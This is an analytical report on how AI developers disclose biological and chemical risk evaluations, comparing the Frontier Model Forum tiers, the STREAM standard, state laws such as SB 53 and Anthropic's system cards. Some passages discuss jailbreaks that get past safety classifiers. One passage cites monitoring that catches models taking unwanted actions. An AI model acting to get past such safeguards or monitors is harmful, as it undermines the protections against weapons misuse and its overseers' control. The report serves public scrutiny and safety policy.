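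Atanda and colleagues instead stress the influence of scientific literature on al-Qaeda. Its deputy leader began the programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals, and the group tried to follow published methods, although the large-scale attack it planned never happened. If both accounts are right, al-Qaeda got the idea from the warnings and the technique from scientific papers. Review reasoning that leaves out the technique could therefore still give someone the idea.

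The lack of a known case is only weakly reassuring, because reviewers have published so few explanations. Suppose they had published ten and none was known to have led to misuse. The true rate could still be as high as 26% per explanation, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit assumes that someone would have noticed every misuse. If investigators would notice only half of them, the limit rises to about 52%.

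They might well notice fewer than half. A misuser who reads a panel's statement, tries something and fails has no reason to tell anyone, and a state with a secret programme would want to keep such an attempt hidden. The account of al-Qaeda's reading relies partly on an article about one of the group's hard drives, and investigators seldom get evidence that good.

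## What may AI developers leave out of published safety reports?

AI developers have to explain dangerous results more often than biosecurity boards do, because several of the largest publish a system card when they release a major model. Two guidelines from 2025 recommend what to report from biological tests, and new state laws limit what developers can redact. Both the guidelines and the laws let developers withhold a good deal. The guidelines are mostly consistent on test scores but differ on how much of the reasoning behind a release decision the public should see. California's law requires developers to explain their redactions but does not expressly require them to give reasons for releasing a model.

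### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from biosafety evaluations of AI models by who should see it. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models. The document covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), red-teaming (exercises in which testers try to get harmful help from a model) and uplift studies.

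| Tier | Audience | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question and general field; an outline of the method; who took part; the models tested; sample tasks; how the testers calculated the results; the main findings; the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Full threat models; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of the results; how the testers enhanced the model |
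| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model; training data; private test sets |

A developer following the brief could tell the public that it had tested the model on virology, and print a sample question with the name of the virus removed. It could report the model's accuracy, how human participants did, and its own risk rating (medium, high or critical) before and after adding safeguards. It could say that it had excluded virology from the training data, but not which data made the model better at a biological test.

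The Forum would share a specific weakness only with people who need to act on it. A wider group could learn about it once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Waiting for the fix is much better, since an unfixed weakness is just as useful to a misuser after 12 months.

Testers often give a model extra training or software tools before testing it, to find out what a determined user could get from it. Many experts told the Forum that developers should publish details of these enhancements, but the group did not reach a consensus. It settled on giving the details to trusted experts and suggested that the public might see a rough measure of effort, such as hours spent.

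### Withholding as the default

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are precautionary, so information goes to a wider audience only when there is "high confidence" that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. In March 2012, by contrast, the NSABB supported publishing the bird flu papers unless it could identify a serious enough danger. The Forum does accept a minimal hazard in the public tier. Without that exception, its rule would keep almost everything private, because a misuser can learn which model to try even from a rating of "high risk".

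Eight of the 18 kinds of information in the brief can change tier depending on the result. Some experts argue that a developer should disclose more than usual when it claims a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

Publishing less about more dangerous models is a sensible way to limit hazards, but the public then learns least about the models it has most reason to ask about. The drop in detail can also reveal the test results. If a developer publishes 20 pages on one model's biology tests and a single paragraph on the next model's, readers can guess that the second model showed dangerous capabilities. A developer could reduce this problem by using the same headings and roughly the same level of detail for every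 model, which would mean saying less about the safe ones or more about the dangerous ones.

The brief is also unclear about whether to name a publicly available model that has a serious weakness. The Forum recommends naming a tested model if it is publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix any problem, but advises against naming it if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

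The brief reflects the "preliminary thinking" of the Forum's member firms, which would also be the ones to follow it. They know their own test results, consulted specialists in the field, and accepted some duties that could embarrass them, such as reporting public benchmarks in full and admitting a study's limitations. But they also benefit from secrecy in ways unrelated to biology. The Forum cites both proprietary concerns and the risk of misuse as reasons to keep training data private, so outsiders could not tell which reason had decided a particular case.

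The tiers consist almost entirely of evidence, one of the six parts of a review. The brief covers test questions, methods and findings at length, but it has no entry for who decided to release the model, what else they considered, or whether anyone objected. A developer could follow the brief closely and still publish almost none of the reasoning in its own review.

### How STREAM came about

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more demanding standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They work mainly at research organisations outside the AI companies, including METR, SecureBio and GovAI. They argued that AI developers' reports often omit basic facts about how the tests were done and how the results affected the developer's judgement. They also pointed to companies in other industries that used flawed or selective evidence to defend their products,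 such as Volkswagen with its diesel emissions tests.

They began with a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written earlier. The three lead authors extended it separately and then combined their drafts. They revised the combined draft after hearing from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent reports, so the team could find and reword questions that people interpreted differently.

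AI companies therefore had some influence over STREAM too. McCaslin and colleagues wanted a standard that companies could meet without much extra work, and they changed or removed criteria that reviewers said might be sensitive. Unlike the Forum's member firms, they were not mainly writing rules for themselves.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Number of criteria | What a reader should learn |
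|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What kind of misuse the test is about, and which scores would be worrying or reassuring |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote and marked them, and whether the markers agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and how hard testers tried to get its best performance |
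| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and the results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded from the results, and how |

A report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Some criteria apply only to certain tests, since a multiple-choice test, for instance, has no human markers to describe. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it gets less than full marks on any criterion, but they give partial credit because an incomplete account is better than none. Published reports vary a good deal in how much of this information they include.

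A STREAM score measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could receive full marks for perfectly describing a badly designed test, and a model with a high-scoring report could be extremely dangerous. STREAM's first version is meant for benchmarks, so it doesn't cover some questions raised by uplift studies and red-teaming, such as whether volunteers in a study resemble the people who might misuse a model.

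### What STREAM asks about the decision

The criteria on interpreting results come closest to asking for review reasoning. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report:

- what they concluded about the model's capabilities and risk, what they did as a result, and how much each test contributed;
- what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether they had committed to this interpretation before the test;
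- how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, with a further forecast for 12 to 24 months if they will release it as open source;
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release;
- any notable uncertainty or disagreement, and how they dealt with it.

The request for advance commitments is especially useful. In one of the paper's invented examples, a developer decides before testing that a score below 60% will be strong evidence that the model lacks a particular skill, and that a higher score will lead to more tests. If the model then scores 65%, the developer cannot easily explain the result away. Such a threshold, like a review panel's criteria, is usually safe to publish.

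The question about time is a response to news reports that some safety teams had only days or hours to consider results before a release. A date range reveals nothing about biology, but it can show that a careful-sounding conclusion was rushed. The forecasts are a little riskier to publish because, while they give governments and other companies time to prepare, a patient misuser can also use them to decide when to try again.

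To show how a report could disclose disagreement, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a safety team in which three of the eight members object, each for a different reason. An outside panel backs the majority by two votes to one. The company's leaders hear both sides and release the model with closer monitoring and an earlier date for new tests. A reader of that account could judge whether the dissenters had the better argument without learning about any pathogen. The disclosure of the NSABB's split vote on Fouchier's paper is a real example.

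STREAM requires less detail about the other parts of a review. Developers must give the qualifications of the people who grade the tests, but not of the people who decide whether to release the model. They also don't have to list the options they rejected, such as delaying the release or limiting it to selected customers, so a company could get full marks without disclosing whether anyone proposed withholding the model.

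### How STREAM treats sensitive details

McCaslin and colleagues do not expect developers to publish hazardous information, such as detailed information about acquiring chemical or biological weapons. A developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and says so in its report. The developer then publishes a statement from that body about the omitted material.

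The developer can use this arrangement whenever it reasonably believes that publishing the information would not be in the public interest, even for criteria that McCaslin and colleagues did not mark as sensitive. They give little guidance on what the independent body should say. Confirming that it received the material is much weaker than saying that it read the material and found that it supports the developer's conclusion. Whether the body can honestly say the latter depends on how much access and time it gets.

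In one of the paper's model answers, an invented developer lists "unreported internal testing" among its important evidence and says it cannot describe the tests in detail because of information hazards. It says the tests confirmed that a higher risk rating was unnecessary. Without those details, the public cannot check a claim that helped to decide the rating. The developer also reports that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and independently confirmed the rating, which makes the omission easier to accept.

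McCaslin and colleagues allow heavy redaction of sample questions as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. Their example leaves the question's structure visible. They mark some gaps only as redacted, name the type of material missing from others, and give an approximate length for the two longest. These details help readers judge what they are missing, but a developer should check that neither the label nor the length reveals the content.

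### One result reported both ways

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 multiple-choice questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory. The developer has said in advance that a score below 50 would rule out a dangerous level of skill. The model gets 70 right, and a group of virologists averages 64. The developer concludes that the model has reached the developer's capability threshold and releases it with stronger safeguards. Two of the seven people on the safety team wanted to delay the release. The testers also noticed that the model did unusually well on one kind of laboratory work.

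| What the developer knows | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 70 and the virologists averaged 64 | Public | Public, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| A sample question | Public, with the virus's name removed | Public, with hazardous parts removed and a note on whether the question is typical |
| Who might misuse the skill, and how | A general research question for the public; the full threat model for trusted experts | Public: the type of person, the type of weapon and the skill that would help them |
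| How testers enhanced the model | At most a general account for the public; details for trusted experts | Public in detail, except for sensitive parts that an independent body has seen |
| The kind of laboratory work the model did best on | Trusted experts or private | The developer may omit it if an independent body has seen it |
| How much the score counted in the decision | The overall risk level for the public; detailed interpretation for trusted experts | Public |
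| Two of the seven wanted a delay | Not covered | Public, with a summary of the reasons |

The guidelines agree on most of what the public should learn about the score, but STREAM also asks for a measure of uncertainty, which matters here. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 79% and includes the virologists' average of 64%. A reader who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that the model had beaten the experts, which the test does not establish. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to mention limited statistical power among a study's limitations, but a general caution is easier to overlook than an interval printed next to the score.

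In practice, STREAM and the Forum's guidelines conflict most over what to publish about how testers enhanced the model. To get full marks under STREAM, a developer that gave the model extra training must describe the data it used. The Forum keeps specific training data private, even from its trusted networks. Readers need to know whether the testers tried hard enough, because weak testing makes a model look safe, but a description of what worked might help someone else enhance a model the same way. A developer could satisfy most of both guidelines by publishing the hours spent and the general approach, giving the remaining details to a government institute, and publishing the institute's opinion on whether the effort was adequate.

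The disagreement about interpretation seems larger than it needs to be, because a developer could follow STREAM here without disregarding the Forum's brief. The Forum accepts that developers may publish some interpretation at a high level, but would give detailed interpretation only to trusted experts because it may contain hazardous results. The developer in the example could tell the public, without revealing anything about a virus, that the virology score counted for less than a separate uplift study, that two people wanted a delay, and that they doubted the new safeguards would be ready.

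The guidelines also differ on what developers should tell readers about omissions. The Forum does not ask developers to disclose that they have withheld information. Under its guidelines, a public report on the invented model could leave out the model's strength in one kind of laboratory work without saying so. Under STREAM, the developer would have to confirm that it had given the missing information to an independent body.

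### California's rule on redactions

Both guidelines are voluntary, but California requires a version of this notice by law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was more than $500 million in the previous year.

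A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. These summaries can go in a system card. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon and so contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident.

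The law excludes information that is already public in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Without some rule like this, developers would have to count every fact in a textbook as a danger. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's point that repeating public information can be unsafe. Its scope may depend largely on how courts interpret "form". A model that combined 50 scattered papers into a workable plan would arguably have produced information that was not already public in a similar form.

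Developers may redact the documents they publish to comply with the law where this is "necessary" to protect:

- their trade secrets;
- their cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

Developers may also redact whatever another federal or state law requires them to. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

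California's requirement is stricter than the US government's July 2026 policy on pathogen research, which uses a "might compromise" standard and allows unlabelled omissions. A California developer has to show that a redaction is necessary, and readers should be able to tell whether the redaction protects the public or a product.

The developer in the invented example might write: "We have removed two paragraphs about the kind of laboratory work the model did best, because they could help someone misuse the model. The removed text supports our conclusion that the model has reached our threshold." The first sentence describes what kind of material was removed and why. Readers need the second sentence, which goes further than the law requires, to know whether the missing text matters to the conclusion. The notice does reveal that the model is better at some kinds of laboratory work than others,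 but someone who wanted to misuse it could have guessed that.

A notice reading "redacted for public safety" gives a reason but doesn't indicate what kind of information is missing. It would probably be inadequate unless the developer could argue that even a general description would be dangerous. That will sometimes be true, as with a threat that nobody outside the company has thought of. But a developer could also use the argument to avoid describing something embarrassing, and readers would see the same notice in both cases.

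### Can a developer avoid redacting by writing less?

California's SB 53 has a larger gap because it requires only summaries of risk assessments and does not define "redaction", although it defines 12 other terms. On a natural reading, a developer must describe and justify passages it blacks out, but not subjects it leaves out of a summary. A developer that publishes a one-page summary omitting a subject would therefore have less to explain than one that publishes a long assessment with two paragraphs on that subject blacked out.

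The rule has more force for the framework, because the developer must publish the document itself. A separate provision limits what developers covered by the law can leave out of a summary, by barring them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. If the invented developer wrote that its team had reviewed the results and supported the release, without mentioning the two people who wanted a delay, a court might find the statement misleading. But the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it does not require the developer to discuss its team's opinions.

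California could close the gap by requiring developers to list the subjects they assessed but left out of the summary and briefly explain why, as they must for redactions. STREAM already asks for something similar when developers withhold sensitive details.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has almost the same redaction rule as California's law. Legislators replaced the original article through an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), repeats California's grounds for redaction, its duty to describe the character and justification of redactions, and its five-year retention period. It also requires only summaries of risk assessments, so it has the same gap.

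The two laws differ here mainly in what they require of the framework. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" matters such as capability thresholds and outside testing, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these matters. A vague framework could therefore be harder to publish in New York, though developers can still redact details on the permitted grounds.

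New York will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts as contents of the statement, but not the unredacted text of safety documents. The office can, however, prescribe the statement's form and the information it needs.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, may let outsiders see more of the private record. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, and as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, the audits will be annual, and the law sets requirements for accessing, keeping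 and publishing their results. Its rule on redactions is probably close to California's because the law is partly modelled on California's, but the rule could still differ.

The European Union relies more on its regulator. In 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send a full report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove material that would undermine their safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information.

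| | Permitted grounds | Duty to explain | Who sees the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows | The developer keeps it for five years and has no routine duty to submit it |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | The same |
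| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably similar | Probably similar | Independent auditors may see it once annual audits begin |
| EU Code of Practice | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | A high-level summary, with no duty to describe each removal | The AI Office |

California's public can learn more about why text is missing, while the EU's regulator can learn more about what the text says, so neither arrangement replaces the other. A Californian reader may be told that a passage was removed to protect public safety but have no way to check whether that is true. In the EU, the published summary need not show where the developer removed anything, so a reader may have to trust that the AI Office noticed a problem in the full report.

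### What is in force, and how a state could challenge a redaction

Of the three state laws, only California's, which took effect on 1 January 2026, will be in force in December. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's takes effect the same day, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but its audit requirement starts in January 2028. The EU Code already applies to the developers that have signed it.

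In California, the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, an unofficial copy of the statute. Violations include failing to publish a "compliant document", and publishing a report with unexplained redactions would arguably count as one. Illinois has set the same maximum penalties.

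The attorney general could most easily challenge a redaction that the developer hadn't described, because the published report would be enough to prove the violation. It would be much harder to show that a redaction was unnecessary. The state would need the unredacted text, which is presumably why developers must keep it, and a specialist who could judge whether the missing passage was dangerous. The developer could reply that the specialist was underestimating the risk, and a court might hesitate to order publication if the developer might be right.

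A dispute over trade-secret redactions would be easier to handle than one over safety redactions, because a mistake would cost the company money but not endanger the public. An attorney general could therefore start by asking developers to separate their commercial redactions from safety ones. SB 53 does not explicitly require this, but a developer that has properly described the justification for each redaction will already have done it.

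## What do system cards and risk reports say about biological and chemical risk decisions?

In the spring of 2025, before STREAM or California's law existed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a report on a new model that included tests of its biological and chemical knowledge. Those reports show what developers chose to disclose when they had no common standard. Since then, Anthropic has published much more about how it reaches its decisions, and has admitted that its biological filters did not run on some of its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

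### How three reports from 2025 scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, which the three researchers had helped to write. They picked companies that were already among the most open, so the results probably make the industry look more open than it is. For most tests, two of them scored every criterion separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by a vote. They sent the scores to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finishing. They did not score uplift studies or red-teaming.

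Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, and the comparison counted 23. At least one report fully met eight of these, and another eight were only partly met, even in the best report. No developer came close to matching those 16 on any single test. Counting partly met criteria, the o3 report met 11 of the 20 that applied to one test and 8 of 22 on another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

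None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. No developer printed a sample question, fully described how its testers tried to get the model's best performance, or stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion.

Anthropic reported a score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not publish a sample question. Readers therefore could not tell whether the questions tested publicly available facts or the kind of planning that would help an attacker. Reed and colleagues thought a redacted question would usually be enough to show the difference.

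OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did nothing improper, because it had disclosed its format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader of the report would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory, when the easier test may have been unable to show the improvement.

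Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published research and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough for the virology test, because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

These last two omissions had little to do with hazards, since the human scores were already public and a warning about an easy test format would not help anyone make a weapon. Reed and colleagues also gave credit for details that a developer withheld as sensitive if an outside body vouched for them. Security therefore explains only part of the low scores.

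A later OpenAI card had a similar problem outside biology, in its account of models taking unwanted actions. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI reported how well its monitoring caught "Level 3" incidents but didn't define that severity level. The monitoring caught 20 of 21 such incidents (95%), but only 69% of a wider set of 63 that included borderline cases. Without a definition, readers can't tell which figure to rely on.

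### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. It also expects to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its models and safeguards together.

Both documents separate two dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, defines a model as having reached the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model has reached CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

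Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first of the risk reports, discusses the same two dangers as separate "threat models". For known weapons, Anthropic accepted that its best models might be able to give dangerous help, but argued that its safeguards were strong enough to prevent it. For novel weapons, it argued that the models were not capable enough to give such help. The public can check much more of the second argument, because test scores are safer to publish than the weak points of a safeguard.

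### The argument about known weapons

The most direct evidence is a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% and the Claude group scored 63%. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 2.53 times, below its threshold for concern of 2.8 times, which is equivalent to a score of about 70%. Every plan contained critical errors.

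Anthropic gives the score as 63% plus or minus 13 points. If that is an ordinary margin of error, the true figure could be from 50% to 76%. That range includes the threshold, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Even with this result, Anthropic said it could no longer comfortably rule out the danger, and it gave Opus 4 its stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

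The trial also tested an older model, Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, while the most capable model covered by the February report was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic now saves these expensive trials for weaker models, which might qualify for the lighter ASL-2 protections, and automatically applies ASL-3 to any model that does about as well as Opus 4 on automated tests. A new trial would not have changed Opus 4.6's safeguards, so the policy saves money without obviously reducing safety. But the public does not learn how much more help Opus 4.6 could give than Opus 4, and that difference would affect how much damage could follow if the safeguards failed.

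The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a new way past the classifiers, called a jailbreak, that works across many questions. On average, more than 100 people have taken part each month. The company also looks for jailbreaks on sale online and protects the trained model's files from theft.

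Anthropic's case relies heavily on the assumption that someone without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only briefly, or makes the answers worse, would then be of limited use. Anthropic admits that it cannot be confident in this assumption, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. It thinks the classifiers would still help in that case, but it is less confident in them.

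In 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February, it knew of none in at least six months, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that outsiders reported privately. Anthropic did not say how long, although a typical repair time would be useful to readers without giving a misuser much help.

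It gave more detail about exceptions to the rules. One large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users were also exempt. US government users with security clearances could also use the models without classifiers, on isolated networks. From these numbers, readers can see how far the company relies on vetting people instead of filtering what they ask.

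Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability, so readers cannot tell whether another careful person would use the same words for a risk ten times larger.

### The argument about novel weapons

Anthropic had several results that bore on novel weapons, and they pointed in different directions.

| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 | Comparison | What it suggests |
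|---|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions about harmless organisms | 0.603 | People with PhDs scored 0.14 | Concern |
| Six short computing tasks in biology | Passed the lower threshold on all six and the upper on three | Thresholds set for each task | Some concern |
| Difficult analysis of biological data | 0.615 | People scored 0.573 | Some concern |
| Experts planning demanding virology work with the model's help | 5.6 critical errors on average | An average of 1.8 or more counted as reassuring | Reassurance |
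| Experts writing about new biological methods with the model's help | No report worried every expert who judged it, but some reports worried some of them | No fixed pass mark given | Mostly reassurance |

Automated tests suggested that Opus 4.6 outperformed specialists, but the results of trials with people were more modest. Experts who questioned the model over two days found that it sped up their research and produced plenty of ideas, but rarely anything new. It also invented references, agreed with the experts too readily and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

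Anthropic gave more weight to the human results and judged the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. That is reasonable, since developing a new weapon would require judgement over a long project and the automated tests measure isolated skills. But the company admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons, so nobody can be very confident that the expert trials measured the right kinds.

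An error here would also be more serious than an error about known weapons, because Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the uses that might contribute to a novel weapon. The company explained that blocking every such use could obstruct valuable research in the life sciences, and that it was unsure whether it could make the risk very low without unacceptable drawbacks. Developers rarely include such explanations in their reports. Anthropic described an option it had not taken and gave the main reason against it, without revealing information that someone could misuse.

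### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic marked at least ten omissions in its February argument about known weapons. All of them concern safeguards or ways to get around safeguards, and none removes a test score. Anthropic attributes eight to "public safety considerations" and marks two as redacted without giving a reason.

One of the two unexplained omissions is a change to the company's safeguards since 2025. The other is a route by which someone might get dangerous help. Anthropic lists eight such routes, beginning with a publicly known jailbreak, but leaves the seventh blank. It says it considers all the later routes less likely than the first, but not whether it considers the seventh merely less likely or very unlikely. The verdict on known weapons depends partly on the answer, which Anthropic could have given in one more sentence without describing the route.

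California's requirement to describe each redaction was already in force. The phrase "public safety considerations" gives a reason for a redaction, and the surrounding text usually indicates what kind of material is missing. The blank seventh route has no stated reason and little description. It is unclear whether this breaks the law, because Anthropic says the risk report may serve some legal requirements but is not meant to satisfy all of them, and that it addresses others in separate documents.

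Anthropic redacted nothing in the tables of test results because it described the tests too generally to need redactions. Most tests get two or three sentences, and none comes with a sample question. The company left out the questions and answers without marking the omissions, so counting redactions would make it seem completely open about its tests.

### Would publishing the test questions settle the matter?

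Anthropic agrees that these scores do not establish how dangerous a model is in the real world. The company wrote in February that it could not easily tell from strong test results how much a model would help a misuser over a project lasting months. It gave three reasons: it does not know how skilled the misusers would be, experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is, and its testers have to use safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

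Publishing every question would remove none of these doubts, and developers have good reasons to keep most of their test material private. Some questions are hazardous, and, as Reed and colleagues acknowledged, publishing a test can spoil it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory.

Those reasons do not cover how Anthropic got from the scores to the verdict. Opus 4.6 passed the upper threshold on three of the six computing tasks, and Anthropic does not say how many passes would have changed the verdict. Readers who knew this could look for that number in the next card, or ignore the test if even passing all six would have made no difference.

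The problem is becoming more pressing as models improve. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated an earlier warning that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", partly because, it said, models were reaching or passing the scores they were supposed to stay below to show they were safe. As this happens more often, verdicts depend more on expert opinion, and readers have more need to know who held which opinion and why.

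### A rewritten threshold and the September cards

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to do harm, but that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a new threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" such people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold.

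The models would arguably have crossed the threshold under the old wording. The new wording may still be better, because a tool that speeds up experts does less to spread the ability to make new weapons than one that replaces them. But a company that relaxes a rule just as its products are about to break it should expect suspicion. Anthropic published both the possible uplift and the new wording, which helps because readers who prefer the old rule can apply it themselves.

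The September cards use the new threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic vets the people and organisations that use Mythos. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Biologists whose work the filters impede can apply for fewer restrictions through a verification programme. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that the programme also serves users of the newer Opus 5.5.

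Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, briefly explains in its summary how test results led to the choice of safeguards. The model's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. It had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2, so it did not cross that threshold either. It therefore got the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

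Naming disqualifying weaknesses is an improvement on 2025, when no developer said what would change its conclusion. If a later model lacks those weaknesses, Anthropic will need a new argument. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 is weaker support, because successive models could each improve only modestly on the last and still eventually cross the threshold.

"The same safeguards" is also ambiguous. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85% to reduce mistaken refusals, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A month later, the summary of the Fable 5.1 card said the new model would have the safeguards that Anthropic had "deployed with Claude Fable 5". Without a date, readers could take that to mean either the original filters or the looser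 ones.

A blogger was able to question one of Anthropic's filter decisions only because the company had published both the test scores and its reasoning. Anthropic released Opus 5 with lighter biology filters than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi noted that Opus 5 did marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, and asked why Fable 5 needed stricter filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 had other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work and misjudging the scope of a task. The newer Opus 5.5 has the stricter filters, though nothing shows that the criticism caused the change.

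### Which parts of the review are missing

The table covers the February decisions on Opus 4.6, for which the system card and the risk report can be read together.

| Part of the review | What Anthropic published | What it left out or left vague |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The teams that tested the model, a separate team that criticised their findings, and the two people who decided: the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | How the outside experts' advice affected the decision |
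| Criteria | The thresholds, with pass marks for some tests | What happens when the tests disagree |
| Options considered | Wider filters against novel weapons, and the reason for not adding them yet | Whether anyone proposed a delay or a more limited release because of biological risk |
| Judgement and dissent | A verdict on each danger, with its uncertainties, and disagreements among outside experts | Probabilities, and any disagreement among staff over the verdicts |
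| Conditions | The protection level, monitoring plans and number of exemptions | Some safeguards and vetting rules, for public safety |
| Evidence | Scores, comparisons with people and short accounts of the trials | Sample questions and the model's answers |

Evidence is well covered by the standards of 2025. The most avoidable omissions concern options and dissent, where disclosure would carry little risk.

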